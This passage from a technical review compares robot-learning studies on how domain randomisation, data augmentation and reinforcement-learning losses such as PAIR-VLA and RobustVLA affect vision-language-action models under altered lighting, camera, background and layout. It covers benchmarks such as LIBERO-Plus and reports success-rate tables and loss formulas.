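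In the real world, VIRAL completed 54 of 59 consecutive cycles. An expert operator completed every cycle, and a novice completed 73 per cent. Xue and colleagues report that the robot kept completing the task when they changed the lighting, tablecloth, table height and objects, but they present these tests as videos without success rates.

### Lighting or camera position

Two studies from 2026 disagree about which kind of randomisation matters most. In *VLK*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 to walk to objects and move boxes in a laboratory and an apartment. They scanned both places with a phone, reconstructed them in 3D, and generated 48,000 movement sequences in each, with matching images from the robot's camera. A large pretrained model learned to predict the next second of movement by imitating these sequences. They used reinforcement learning only to train a separate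 controller, which carries out the movements and receives no images.

Wang and colleagues tested four versions on walking in the simulated laboratory, with both the lighting and the camera altered. Without randomisation in training, the success rate was 41 per cent. Randomising only the camera raised it to 48 per cent, randomising only the lighting raised it to 87 per cent, and randomising both raised it to 90 per cent.

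Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, reached almost the reverse conclusion after more than 10,000 attempts with a real two-armed robot. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as pressing a bell and stacking two bowls. Without randomisation, real-world success averaged 7 per cent. Randomising each factor separately raised it to 13 per cent for lighting, 15 for backgrounds, 21 for camera position and 27 for table height. Adding distractors had almost no effect, at 8 per cent. Randomising all five together raised success to 38 per cent.

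The studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the ranking:

| | Wang and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Moves with the robot's head | Fixed |
| Camera shift in training | Up to 2 cm and 3 degrees | Up to 1 cm |
| Task compared | Walking to an object | Five tasks for two arms |
| Precision needed | Within 50 cm | Often a few centimetres or less |
| Place of test | Simulation | Real robot |
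| Changes in test | Lighting and camera together | Background, lighting, objects or distractors, one at a time |

The test conditions explain much of the VLK result. If the camera changes in the test were as small as those in training, they were unlikely to stop the robot from reaching its target. A camera that points 3 degrees to one side misplaces an object 3 metres away by about 16 cm, well within the 50 cm allowed, and the robot can correct its course as it approaches. Walking also moves the camera, so even the version trained without camera randomisation had received images of the room from many positions. The lighting varied much more. Its brightness ranged nearly fourfold in training, and it could come from any direction.

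A camera error of a centimetre can make the two-armed robot's gripper miss the bell. Jin and colleagues never deliberately moved the camera or the table in the real tests, but a real set-up always differs slightly from the simulated one. James and colleagues had the same problem in 2017 when they trained with a fixed camera.

Randomising the table's height may also help in another way. If the height is fixed, the policy can memorise how far to lower the gripper, but when it varies by up to 3 cm either way, the policy has to judge the distance from the image. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning to rely more on vision, as Jin and colleagues suggest, and not from resistance to a changed view.

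### What each kind of randomisation protects against

Jin and colleagues publish the number of successes in every test, so it is possible to check this explanation. Pooling the attempts for all five tasks gives these success rates on the real robot:

| Randomised in training | Unaltered scene | New background | New lighting | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| Distractors | 13% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
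| Lighting | 22% | 11% | 17% | 6% |
| Background | 23% | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| Camera position | 34% | 17% | 26% | 13% |
| Table height | 42% | 24% | 32% | 15% |
| All five | 51% | 38% | 45% | 25% |

Camera and table-height randomisation help even when the scene is unaltered (first column of results). The policy trained without randomisation failed in 88 per cent of these attempts, so its main problem was transferring from simulation to reality. Camera and height randomisation improved this transfer the most, and the resulting higher success rate in the unaltered scene explains why they also lead in the other columns.

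The policies rank differently by the share of their success in the unaltered scene that they kept after a change. With distractors on the table, the policy trained with distractors kept about two thirds, while the others trained on a single factor or none kept roughly a third. Against new backgrounds, the policy trained with varied backgrounds kept 73 per cent, and the others kept 48 to 58 per cent. The gap was smaller under new lighting, where the policy trained with varied lighting kept 79 per cent and the others kept 67 to 77 per cent.

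In each case, training with the same kind of change gave the best protection against it. The evidence for distractors is weak, because the policy trained with them succeeded in only 16 of 120 attempts in the unaltered scene. But the pattern would reconcile the two studies. Wang and colleagues started with a system that reached its target in 994 of 1,000 simulated walks, so their comparison mostly measured protection against the lighting and camera changes they had added. Jin and colleagues started with a policy that barely worked on the real robot, and the factors that made it work ranked highest.

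Their lighting tests were also fairly mild. New lighting lowered success less than any other change, so lighting randomisation had less to improve. In the study of reinforcing bars, by contrast, the policy trained without appearance randomisation succeeded in 91.1 per cent of attempts in its own unchanging scene but only 2.8 per cent when the test varied the appearance. If the researchers had tested only in the unchanging scene, appearance randomisation would have seemed almost unnecessary. Leaving out viewpoint randomisation lowered success only from 96.1 to 90.2 per cent.

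### Variety, realism and reinforcement learning

The frequency of the scene changes also mattered. When Jin and colleagues redrew the background in every frame instead of once per demonstration, average real-world success rose from 15 to 21 per cent. Varying the camera in every frame raised it from 21 to 27 per cent, while doing the same with lighting hardly changed it. They believe that constant variation stops the policy from overfitting to a static scene. A simpler explanation is that 100 demonstrations with one background each contain only 100 backgrounds, whereas a new one in every frame gives thousands. Dai and colleagues' agents trained long enough to see many scenes either way, which may be why the frequency made no difference to their gap in the plain scene.

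The same study also tested realism separately from variety, unlike DoorMan's comparison of colours and textures. All versions used all five kinds of randomisation, but the rendering quality differed. Ray tracing, which follows the paths of light to produce realistic shadows and reflections, raised average real-world success from 15 per cent with the simplest renderer to 30 per cent, and more detailed ray tracing raised it to 38 per cent. Jin and colleagues call the last improvement marginal, although it was 8 points. Nearly half of it came from the task of placing a cup. Variety did not make up for crude images in this study, although Tobin and colleagues had succeeded in 2017 with textures that looked nothing like real ones.

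Reinforcement learning helped about as much as randomisation. Jin and colleagues trained a model by imitation in a clean simulation, then trained it further with GRPO, still without randomisation. Average real-world success rose from 5.6 to 33.4 per cent, close to the 38 per cent that imitation had reached with all five kinds of randomisation. With randomisation during reinforcement learning, success reached 42.8 per cent. The results are not exactly comparable, because the model trained by reinforcement learning produced its actions in a different form. It was also trained on many more attempts than the 100 demonstrations per task and, unlike a policy that only imitates, could learn from its own failures.

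## Reinforcement learning applied to large pretrained robot models

Jin and colleagues' last result does not show whether reinforcement learning made their model better at recognising objects in unfamiliar scenes or only better at handling them. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities. They trained one vision-language-action model by imitation and by PPO, then ran separate tests of its vision, its understanding of objects and instructions, and its movements.

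### Imitation and PPO on the same task

The model was OpenVLA, whose only visual input is the current camera image. A simulated arm had to pick up the object named in the instruction and put it on a yellow plate. Each training episode used one of 16 objects and one of 16 table surfaces, and the positions of the object and plate varied.

The imitation version learned from 16,000 demonstrations computed by a motion-planning program. Using up to 64,000 did not improve it further. The PPO version started from a model trained to imitate only 140 demonstrations, then practised in the simulator. It earned a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object, and 1 for placing it on the plate.

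Five tests changed the camera image. One used five new table surfaces. In the other four, Liu and colleagues laid a texture over the image like a half-transparent sheet, and cropped and resized it differently at every time step so that it flickered. It covered either the foreground (the object, plate and arm) or the whole image, and made up 30 per cent of the mixture in the weak version and 50 per cent in the strong one. The last two columns give each success rate as a share of the same model's success under training conditions:

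| Test | Imitation | PPO | Share kept, imitation | Share kept, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Texture on foreground, weak | 71.9% | 83.3% | 92% | 89% |
| Texture on foreground, strong | 55.7% | 63.0% | 71% | 67% |
| Texture on whole image, weak | 70.8% | 85.4% | 91% | 91% |
| Texture on whole image, strong | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |

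PPO had a higher success rate than imitation in every test, by 7 to 16 points, but it also led by 16 points under training conditions. Liu and colleagues conclude that PPO only matched imitation on vision, in the sense that both versions kept about 82 per cent of their original success on average.

The difference was much larger in the tests of movement, where PPO kept 83 per cent of its success rate and imitation kept 51 per cent. When the object jumped to a new place during the attempt, PPO succeeded in 74.5 per cent of episodes and imitation in 28.6 per cent. In the tests of meaning, such as new objects and reworded instructions, PPO kept 78 per cent and imitation 69 per cent. One of these tests also changed the scene locally by adding a second, irrelevant receptacle to the table, and the two versions again kept almost the same share, 87 and 86 per cent.

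### Whether the training scenes set the limit

Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method makes a model robust to visual changes beyond the variety in its training scenes. Both methods used the same 16 tables for training. The scores only partly fit this explanation. Both versions coped well with new tables, which resemble the training tables, and badly with strong overlays, which were unlike anything in training. But both also kept about 90 per cent of their success under weak overlays, which were just as unfamiliar. The pretrained vision network probably contributed to this tolerance.

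Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with a stronger imitation model, which they trained on 2,000 demonstrations and stopped early. They also combined imitation with PPO in three ways:

| Training method | Training conditions | Vision tests | Movement tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 82% | 74% | 46% |
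| PPO, starting from the imitation model | 87% | 78% | 51% |
| PPO with continued imitation of demonstrations | 91% | 74% | 74% |
| PPO with a penalty for straying from the imitation model | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| PPO alone, with twice as much practice | 92% | 76% | 82% |

The movement scores differ by up to 36 points but the vision scores by only 4, so something all five models share seems to determine how well they cope with visual changes. It could be the training scenes, as Liu and colleagues propose, or the pretrained network. Telling these apart would require training both kinds of model with different numbers of tables, which neither team did. Poyarkov and colleagues also trained only one or two copies of each model, so differences of a few points mean little.

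Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, report contrary evidence. They used PPO to train $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, on ten simulated tabletop tasks, then tested it on altered versions of such tasks from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025). Although the training scenes contained neither moved cameras nor image noise, success rose from 17.0 to 45.7 per cent with a moved camera and from 12.8 to 40.7 per cent with noise.

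Success in ordinary scenes rose only from 78.8 to 93.2 per cent, while the share of that success the model kept rose from 22 to 49 per cent with a moved camera and from 16 to 44 per cent with noise. Learning the task better therefore does not fully explain these gains. Better visual features cannot explain them either, because Grooten and Vanschoren froze the pretrained vision and language network, and PPO changed only the part of the model that turns the network's features into movements.

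The most likely explanation is that PPO taught the model to recover from mistakes. If a moved camera makes the gripper miss by 2 cm, a robot that tries again can still succeed. Liu and colleagues saw their PPO model recover from failed grasps, while the imitation model continued without responding to the failure. If so, visual errors would be just as common after reinforcement learning but would cause fewer failures. Recovery may help more when the model misjudges an object's position than when it can hardly detect the object.

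The evidence for an added benefit comes mainly from one training run of one model. Grooten and Vanschoren also trained NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, and its success in ordinary scenes rose from 42.0 to 95.4 per cent. Its success in altered scenes rose mostly in proportion. The share of its ordinary-scene success that it kept went from 35 to 41 per cent with a moved camera and from 56 to 53 per cent with noise. Both models were also fairly weak after their initial imitation training, and the study did not compare them with a model trained for longer by imitation alone.

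### Edited images for the critic only

Grooten and Vanschoren also added data augmentation to PPO. When they laid random photographs over the images that the actor received during updates, training collapsed, and the success of $\pi_{0.5}$ in altered scenes fell almost to zero. When only the critic received the augmented images, average success in altered scenes rose from 73.9 to 81.7 per cent. Almuzairee and colleagues, by contrast, had found that small networks benefited from augmenting the actor's images.

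The reason may be PPO's probability ratio. The robot chose each recorded action from a clean image, but the update calculated the action's new probability from an edited one. The ratio can then leave the permitted range just because the images differ. Grooten and Vanschoren observed PPO clipping an unusually large fraction of the updates, and attribute this to the many bad actions the actor produces from edited images.

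The critic can still help the actor indirectly, because PPO uses the critic's estimates to compute the advantages that the actor learns from. As with the smaller control agents, each edit helped most with the changes it resembled. Overlays raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success by 27 points when the images were noisy, and random shifts raised GR00T's success by 19 points when the camera was moved.

### Two losses on the model's actions

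A reward for success gives little information about why an attempt failed. If the arm reaches for a toy car instead of an apple, the missing reward does not show whether the car, the table's colour or the apple's position caused the mistake. In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced PAIR-VLA, which adds two losses to PPO that apply directly to the actions.

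For every camera image $o$, the training system produces two altered versions. The first, $o^{\text{same}}$, keeps everything that matters for the task and replaces the rest:

$$o^{\text{same}}=m\odot o+(1-m)\odot b$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for pixels that belong to the robot, the target object or the plate, and 0 elsewhere. The image $b$ is the background of another scene with all objects removed. The resulting image has no distractors and often a different table, but the correct movement is unchanged. For the second version, $o^{\text{moved}}$, the simulator shifts and turns the target object and renders the scene again, so the correct movement usually changes.

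Both losses use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. With $l$ for the written instruction, the invariance loss is the divergence between the policy's action probabilities for the original image and for the version with a new background:

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o,l)\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o^{\text{same}},l)]\big)\Big]$$

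The sensitivity loss has a minus sign, so training increases the divergence between the original and the version with the moved target, up to a threshold $c$:

$$L_{\text{sens}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\Big(c,\;D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o,l)\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o^{\text{moved}},l)]\big)\Big)\Big]$$

As in VIGOR's consistency losses on encodings and predictions, $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the update treats the second distribution as fixed. The model minimises the sum

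$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}+\alpha L_{\text{inv}}+\beta L_{\text{sens}}$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO objective with its sign reversed. This part uses only the original images, so PAIR-VLA avoids the mismatch in the probability ratio that may have ruined the augmented actors.

Suppose that an apple lies to the left of the gripper and a toy car to the right, and that the arm can only move left, right or down. The real models choose from many more movements, but the calculation is the same. The probabilities below are invented:

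| Image | Left, right, down before training | Left, right, down after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Car removed, new table | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Apple moved to the right | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |

Before training, the toy car draws the arm to the right in some attempts, so the divergence between the first two rows is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.8)+0.3\ln(0.3/0.1)\approx 0.157$. The policy also hardly reacts when the apple moves, so the divergence between the first and third rows is only 0.023. After training, the first divergence is zero and the second is 1.46, which is capped at 0.8, the threshold Peng and colleagues used for OpenVLA. With their weights for that model, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the sum of the two added terms falls from 0.152 to −0.16.

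Neither loss indicates which movement is correct, so only the reward favours moving towards the apple. A policy that ignored the camera would have an invariance loss of zero, and one that always moved away from the apple would have a very good sensitivity loss.

### Four tests and a turned camera

Peng and colleagues trained OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ on a pick-and-place task much like Liu and colleagues' own, with 16 table surfaces and one distractor in each scene. The lighting never changed in training. The tests used new table surfaces, 20 new lighting conditions, target positions outside the training area, or two to eight distractors, half of them unfamiliar objects:

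| Test | OpenVLA, PPO | OpenVLA, PAIR-VLA | $\pi_{0.5}$, PPO | $\pi_{0.5}$, PAIR-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New table surface | 86.98% | 94.53% | 63.54% | 80.21% |
| New lighting | 72.14% | 80.47% | 28.54% | 51.67% |
| New target position | 83.59% | 90.63% | 56.46% | 69.38% |
| Distractors | 68.88% | 82.36% | 36.46% | 50.21% |
| Average | 77.90% | 87.00% | 46.25% | 62.87% |

PAIR-VLA outperformed PPO alone in every test. With eight distractors, the hardest case, OpenVLA succeeded in 72 per cent of episodes with PAIR-VLA and 56 per cent with PPO alone. For $\pi_{0.5}$ the figures were 33 and 21 per cent, so even with PAIR-VLA it failed in about two thirds of episodes.

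These results also bear on Liu and colleagues' explanation. PPO and PAIR-VLA used the same tables and objects in training, so the variety of the training scenes cannot be the only limit on robustness. How the training method uses that variety also matters.

The gain under new lighting is the most surprising, since neither the training scenes nor the altered images varied the light. Replacing the background may have taught the models to depend more on the arm, the target and the plate, but this could explain at most part of the gain, because new lighting also changes how these look. The 2019 Fetch agents similarly coped with dim light after training with only varied colours.

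Faster learning may account for some of the improvement. OpenVLA with PAIR-VLA reached 90 per cent success in familiar scenes after about 80 training steps, whereas PPO alone needed about 240, its entire training run. A model that masters the task earlier will usually do better in altered scenes too. However, each step of PAIR-VLA requires more computation, because the model processes three versions of each image.

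The camera experiment largely avoids this problem. Peng and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.5}$ with the camera turned by 0 to 20 degrees, in steps of 4. PAIR-VLA's invariance loss here compared two camera angles on the same scene instead of two backgrounds. Within the training range, success averaged 70.36 per cent with PAIR-VLA and 70.97 per cent with PPO. At 24 degrees, PAIR-VLA succeeded 38.34 per cent of the time and PPO 27.92 per cent. At 28 degrees, the figures were 32.92 and 20.63 per cent. Since the two models did about equally well within the training range, PAIR-VLA must have improved extrapolation. Still, both succeeded much less often just outside that range.

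A loss on actions suits viewpoint changes well because it requires only the final movement to match across views. The early layers of the network have to respond differently when the camera turns, and the loss leaves them free to do so.

The invariance loss produced most of the improvement. Used alone with $\pi_{0.5}$, it raised average success by 12.61 percentage points, while the sensitivity loss alone added 1.73. With new target positions, the sensitivity loss lowered success from 56.46 to 53.33 per cent, although it concerns this kind of change. This drop could be due to chance, since each score comes from 384 episodes. Still, the weak result is consistent with the loss favouring any change of movement, whether or not the change is correct.

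Adding the sensitivity loss to the invariance loss brought another 4.01 points, mostly with new tables and new lighting. Some of this gain may be due to the choice of $\alpha$. Peng and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ without the sensitivity loss and found that 1 worked best for $\pi_{0.5}$, with gains of more than 10 points in every test. The invariance-only model in their comparison gained just 9.38 points with new tables, so it evidently used another value, perhaps the 4 that they chose for the full method. The sensitivity loss might have added less if the invariance loss had been better tuned.

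### An earlier loss on internal representations

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed a similar idea for small networks. Their agent acts only in one version of the scene, but the training system also renders each situation with a random change $\phi$, such as a new background colour. With $f_\theta$ for the output of the network's last hidden layer, the loss is

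$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big\lVert f_\theta(s)-f_\theta(\phi(s))\big\rVert^2$$

The motive is a bound on how much the return can differ between two versions of the scene, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$:

$$|\eta_1-\eta_2|\le\frac{2\,r_{\max}K}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\lVert\phi_1-\phi_2\rVert_\infty$$

Here $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the expected returns, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $K$ limits how fast the action probabilities change as the image changes. A smaller $K$ guarantees more even performance. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction multiplies the other terms by 20,000, so the bound is too loose to predict scores, but it still gives a reason to reduce $K$.

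In a simple car-racing game with backgrounds of any colour, an agent trained on randomised scenes failed to learn, but agents trained with the added loss learned the game and coped with the new colours. The method did not help outside the range of variation used in training. When Slaoui and colleagues trained agents on only part of the colour range in a pole-balancing task, neither kind of agent did well on the greys left out of training.

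They also tried applying the loss to the network's output, as Aractingi and colleagues had proposed and as PAIR-VLA later did. Strengthening the loss made the agent learn less well, although its performance varied less between colours. They suspected that the loss competes with the reward, since both act directly on the choice of action. In PAIR-VLA, the loss sped up learning. One difference is that its models had already learned the task from about 16,000 demonstrations. If a policy already acts sensibly in simple scenes, the invariance loss can train it to act the same way in varied ones, whereas a new network's actions are arbitrary and not useful to copy.

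### Smoothing the response to noise

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, followed a different principle, that any small change in the input should cause only a small change in the action. Their method, also called RobustVLA, adds two penalties to PPO:

$$R_{\text{Jac}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\lVert\nabla_s\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\rVert^2,\;G\big)\Big],\qquad R_{\text{smooth}}=\mathbb{E}\big\lVert\mu_\theta(s)-\mu_{\theta^-}(s)\big\rVert^2$$

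The first, the Jacobian penalty, measures how steeply the log-probability of the chosen action changes with the input $s$, up to a limit $G$. The second compares the policy's average action $\mu_\theta$ with that of its previous version, $\mu_{\theta^-}$. It keeps the policy from changing abruptly during training and is not directly related to differences between images.

Zhang and colleagues support the penalties with a bound on the return lost to noisy observations. The bound is proportional to the policy's sensitivity times the size of the noise, but it also contains a factor $L^H$, where $L$ is how much the physical system can enlarge a deviation in one step and $H$ is the number of steps. If $L$ is 1.1 and the episode lasts 100 steps, this factor is about 14,000. Like Slaoui and colleagues' bound, this one shows which quantity to reduce but does not predict how much the robot will benefit.

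The tests altered the images from both of the robot's cameras in four groups of simulated tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, a model trained by imitation, was the starting point for the other two models. One of these, RIPT-VLA, was trained further with ordinary reinforcement learning and scored 68.4 per cent overall in *LIBERO-Plus*.

| Change to the image | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
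| Shifted by up to 30% | 40.2% | 39.5% | 42.1% |
| Rotated by up to 30 degrees | 75.1% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| Altered colours and brightness | 95.9% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| One to three small blocks hidden | 95.2% | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Patches replaced by noise | 96.4% | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| Average | 80.6% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning added only 0.2 points to the average and helped only with rotation. This agrees with the results of Poyarkov and colleagues, who also started from a good imitation model. Grooten and Vanschoren found much larger gains from weaker starting points. Reinforcement learning may therefore help less with visual changes when the initial imitation model is better, though the studies also differ in their models and tests. The model failed with most shifted images both before and after reinforcement learning, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't fully explain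 the small gain.

RobustVLA added another 1.7 points, mainly with shifts and rotations. The benefit from reinforcement learning seems larger in a further test that combined rotated images with random errors in the arm's movements, where OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.5 per cent of episodes and RIPT-VLA in 78.2 per cent. However, the rotations may have differed between this test and the one with rotation alone. In the group of long tasks, RIPT-VLA's success rate was 51.0 per cent with rotation alone and 72.2 per cent when movement errors were added, although such errors should not make a task easier.

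The Jacobian penalty has two limitations as a defence against visual changes. To save memory, Zhang and colleagues calculate it from the model's internal encoding of the input instead of the pixels, so it does not restrain the layers that turn pixels into that encoding. If those layers react strongly to a rotated image, the penalty can only soften the effect on the action. The penalty also does not distinguish noise from a small movement of the target, which ought to change the action. PAIR-VLA makes this distinction explicitly, but it requires altered images for which someone has already decided which changes matter.

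### Object masks and real cameras

That requirement is easy to meet in a simulator, which has an exact record of which object each pixel belongs to. PAIR-VLA's masks came from this record, and Peng and colleagues evaluated the method only in simulation. They suggest that a segmentation model, a network that outlines the objects in an image, could provide masks for real photographs. But if the model mistakenly left part of the apple out of a mask, the invariance loss would train the policy to act as though that part were irrelevant.

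The image with the moved target is harder to obtain from a real camera, because a photograph does not show what is behind the apple or how the apple would look from another side. The policy needs no masks after training, so a developer could avoid both problems by training it entirely in simulation and then transferring it to a real robot. Nobody has yet tested whether PAIR-VLA would keep its advantage after the transfer. It may not, since Yin and colleagues saw a sharp drop in performance when they moved their drawer task to a real robot.

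It is also unclear how much the losses themselves contributed. Peng and colleagues compared PAIR-VLA only with ordinary PPO and with versions that lacked one of the losses. They did not test PPO with the replaced-background images as plain data augmentation, for instance through the critic, or apply Slaoui and colleagues' loss to the same models. Either comparison would help show whether the benefit comes from constraining the actions or from the additional images.

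## Seven kinds of change and blocked views in the LIBERO tasks

Researchers who propose a training method usually also choose its tests, so results from different studies are hard to compare. Senyu Fei and colleagues ran the same tests on ten existing models in *LIBERO-Plus*, released in October 2025. A revised version appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026.

The tests build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The tasks form four groups of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Developers typically train a model on about 50 human demonstrations of each task, then test it on the same tasks with the objects in slightly different places. Several models succeed in more than 95 per cent of these standard trials.

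Nine of the ten models learned only from recorded data, mainly by imitating demonstrations. The tenth, RIPT-VLA, also went through reinforcement learning.

### Ten models under the same changes

Five of the seven kinds of change are visual, and the other two alter the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. They varied the colour and direction of the light, its highlights and its shadows, and gave the walls, floor or table new textures. Their "noise" consists of blur, fog and distortions like those of textured glass. Layout changes, which are local, add unfamiliar objects or move and turn the target.

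This table gives success rates in per cent for seven of the models:

| Model | Unaltered | Camera | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
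| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT kept 95 per cent of its success with new backgrounds but only 61 per cent when the camera moved. Camera changes were also the hardest of the five for most of the other models, as they had been for the 2019 Fetch agents.

Even the 59.7 per cent is partly due to the camera on the robot's wrist. OpenVLA-OFT receives one image from that camera and one from a third-person camera that films the scene from outside, and Fei and colleagues moved only the third-person camera. A version of the model without the wrist camera did almost as well in unaltered scenes, but its success fell to 16.8 per cent when the third-person camera moved.

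A wrist camera does not guarantee robustness, however. $\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$, also takes several images, but it dropped to 15.8 per cent. $\pi_0$-FAST, a variant that differs mainly in how it encodes actions, reached 66.4 per cent, so the number of cameras cannot explain the difference.

The supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* reports a small test on a real robot picking up cookies, in which the changes ranked in a different order. Success fell from 67 per cent in the normal scene to 27 per cent with either a moved camera or new backgrounds, and to 33 per cent with noise or a changed layout. The scores at each level of difficulty are multiples of 20, which suggests only five attempts per level, so the order is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that real robots may not tolerate new backgrounds as well as OpenVLA-OFT did in simulation.

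### RIPT-VLA and the model it started from

RIPT-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT score within 3 points of each other in every column. The comparison is useful because RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT with further training. In *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA-OFT by trial and error on the LIBERO tasks, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. This raised its success rate in ordinary scenes from 96.7 to 97.5 per cent.

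The model makes several attempts from the same starting scene. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the others, and the update uses PPO's clipped objective. The starting scenes typically come from the demonstrations, so these attempts add no new lighting, textures or camera positions. Under these conditions, reinforcement learning did not make the model more robust to visual changes. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that PPO handled visual changes only as well as imitation learning did.

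The model may have failed too rarely during training to learn much. If every attempt in a group succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the algorithm discards the group. With a success rate of 96.7 per cent, about three quarters of groups of eight would contain only successes, assuming that failures are spread evenly. RIPT-VLA was also no better than OpenVLA-OFT when the arm started in an unusual pose (36.7 against 37.2 per cent), although Liu and colleagues had found that PPO helped most with movement. The comparison is therefore better evidence about fine-tuning a nearly perfect model than about reinforcement learning in general.

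Tan and colleagues saw a much larger effect on a weak model. After a single demonstration, it succeeded in less than 4 per cent of attempts, and 15 rounds of reinforcement learning raised this to 97 per cent. These results come from familiar scenes, so it is unknown whether such a model would also become more robust.

Differences within the four groups of tasks are also larger than the averages show. In the final benchmark's lighting tests, RIPT-VLA succeeded in 74 per cent of Goal tasks and OpenVLA-OFT in 94 per cent, while in Object tasks RIPT-VLA succeeded in 86 per cent and OpenVLA-OFT in 74 per cent. Since each did better in one of these groups, the results don't suggest that reinforcement learning made the model generally better or worse at coping with light.

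Other methods may do better. The *LIBERO-Plus* project page gives SRPO, which also optimises the policy after pretraining, an average of 82.1 per cent over all seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT averages 69.6 per cent and RIPT-VLA 68.4 per cent.

### Blacking out the cameras

New lighting lowered several models' success rates by only about 10 percentage points. On its own, this suggests that they recognise objects in almost any light. Fei and colleagues checked this by replacing camera images with black frames. Success fell almost to zero when every camera was blacked out, but three models with a working wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of attempts when only the third-person camera was blacked out.

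Those models could evidently do a lot without the third-person view of the whole scene. The arm starts in its usual pose and the objects are close to their usual places, so a learned movement can bring the gripper near the target, and the wrist camera can guide the rest of the movement. If new lighting makes the third-person view hard to interpret, a model may manage in the same way. A high score under new lighting therefore doesn't show that the model can interpret a badly lit scene.

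Fei and colleagues attribute the models' stability under new lighting largely to the wrist camera. They argue that lighting mainly affects the third-person image, but they did not measure how much the wrist image changes, and the same lamps light both views. Comparing the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT tests the claim more directly. The wrist camera helped, but most of the robustness remained without it: the model kept 88 per cent of its success under new lighting with the camera and 72 per cent without it.

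OpenVLA also has only the third-person view and kept just 6 per cent. It shares its pretrained network with OpenVLA-OFT, so how developers adapt a model to the tasks can matter more than the second camera. OpenVLA-OFT predicts several actions at once as continuous numbers, while OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values.

The near-zero score with every camera black is harder to interpret because the strange image may have disrupted the models in some other way. The same problem applies to the low scores with the invisible arm in 2019.

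### Added objects and moved targets

The layout scores combine two tests. For five models, including $\pi_0$ and RIPT-VLA, adding unfamiliar objects to the table lowered success only slightly, while moving or turning the target lowered it sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where the target usually is and had not learned to recognise it.

A policy can therefore be robust to distractors just because it always reaches for the same place on the table. It will ignore a new object beside the target, but it would also ignore the target if somebody moved it. The Jaco agents of 2019 could not have used this shortcut, because the position of their ball varied too widely.

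Tests of the instructions support the same conclusion. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate in the Object tasks hardly changed. When they asked for butter instead of alphabet soup, with both in the scene, the arm still put the soup in the basket. The arrangement of the objects had apparently been enough to identify the task during training, so the model could succeed there without using the instruction.

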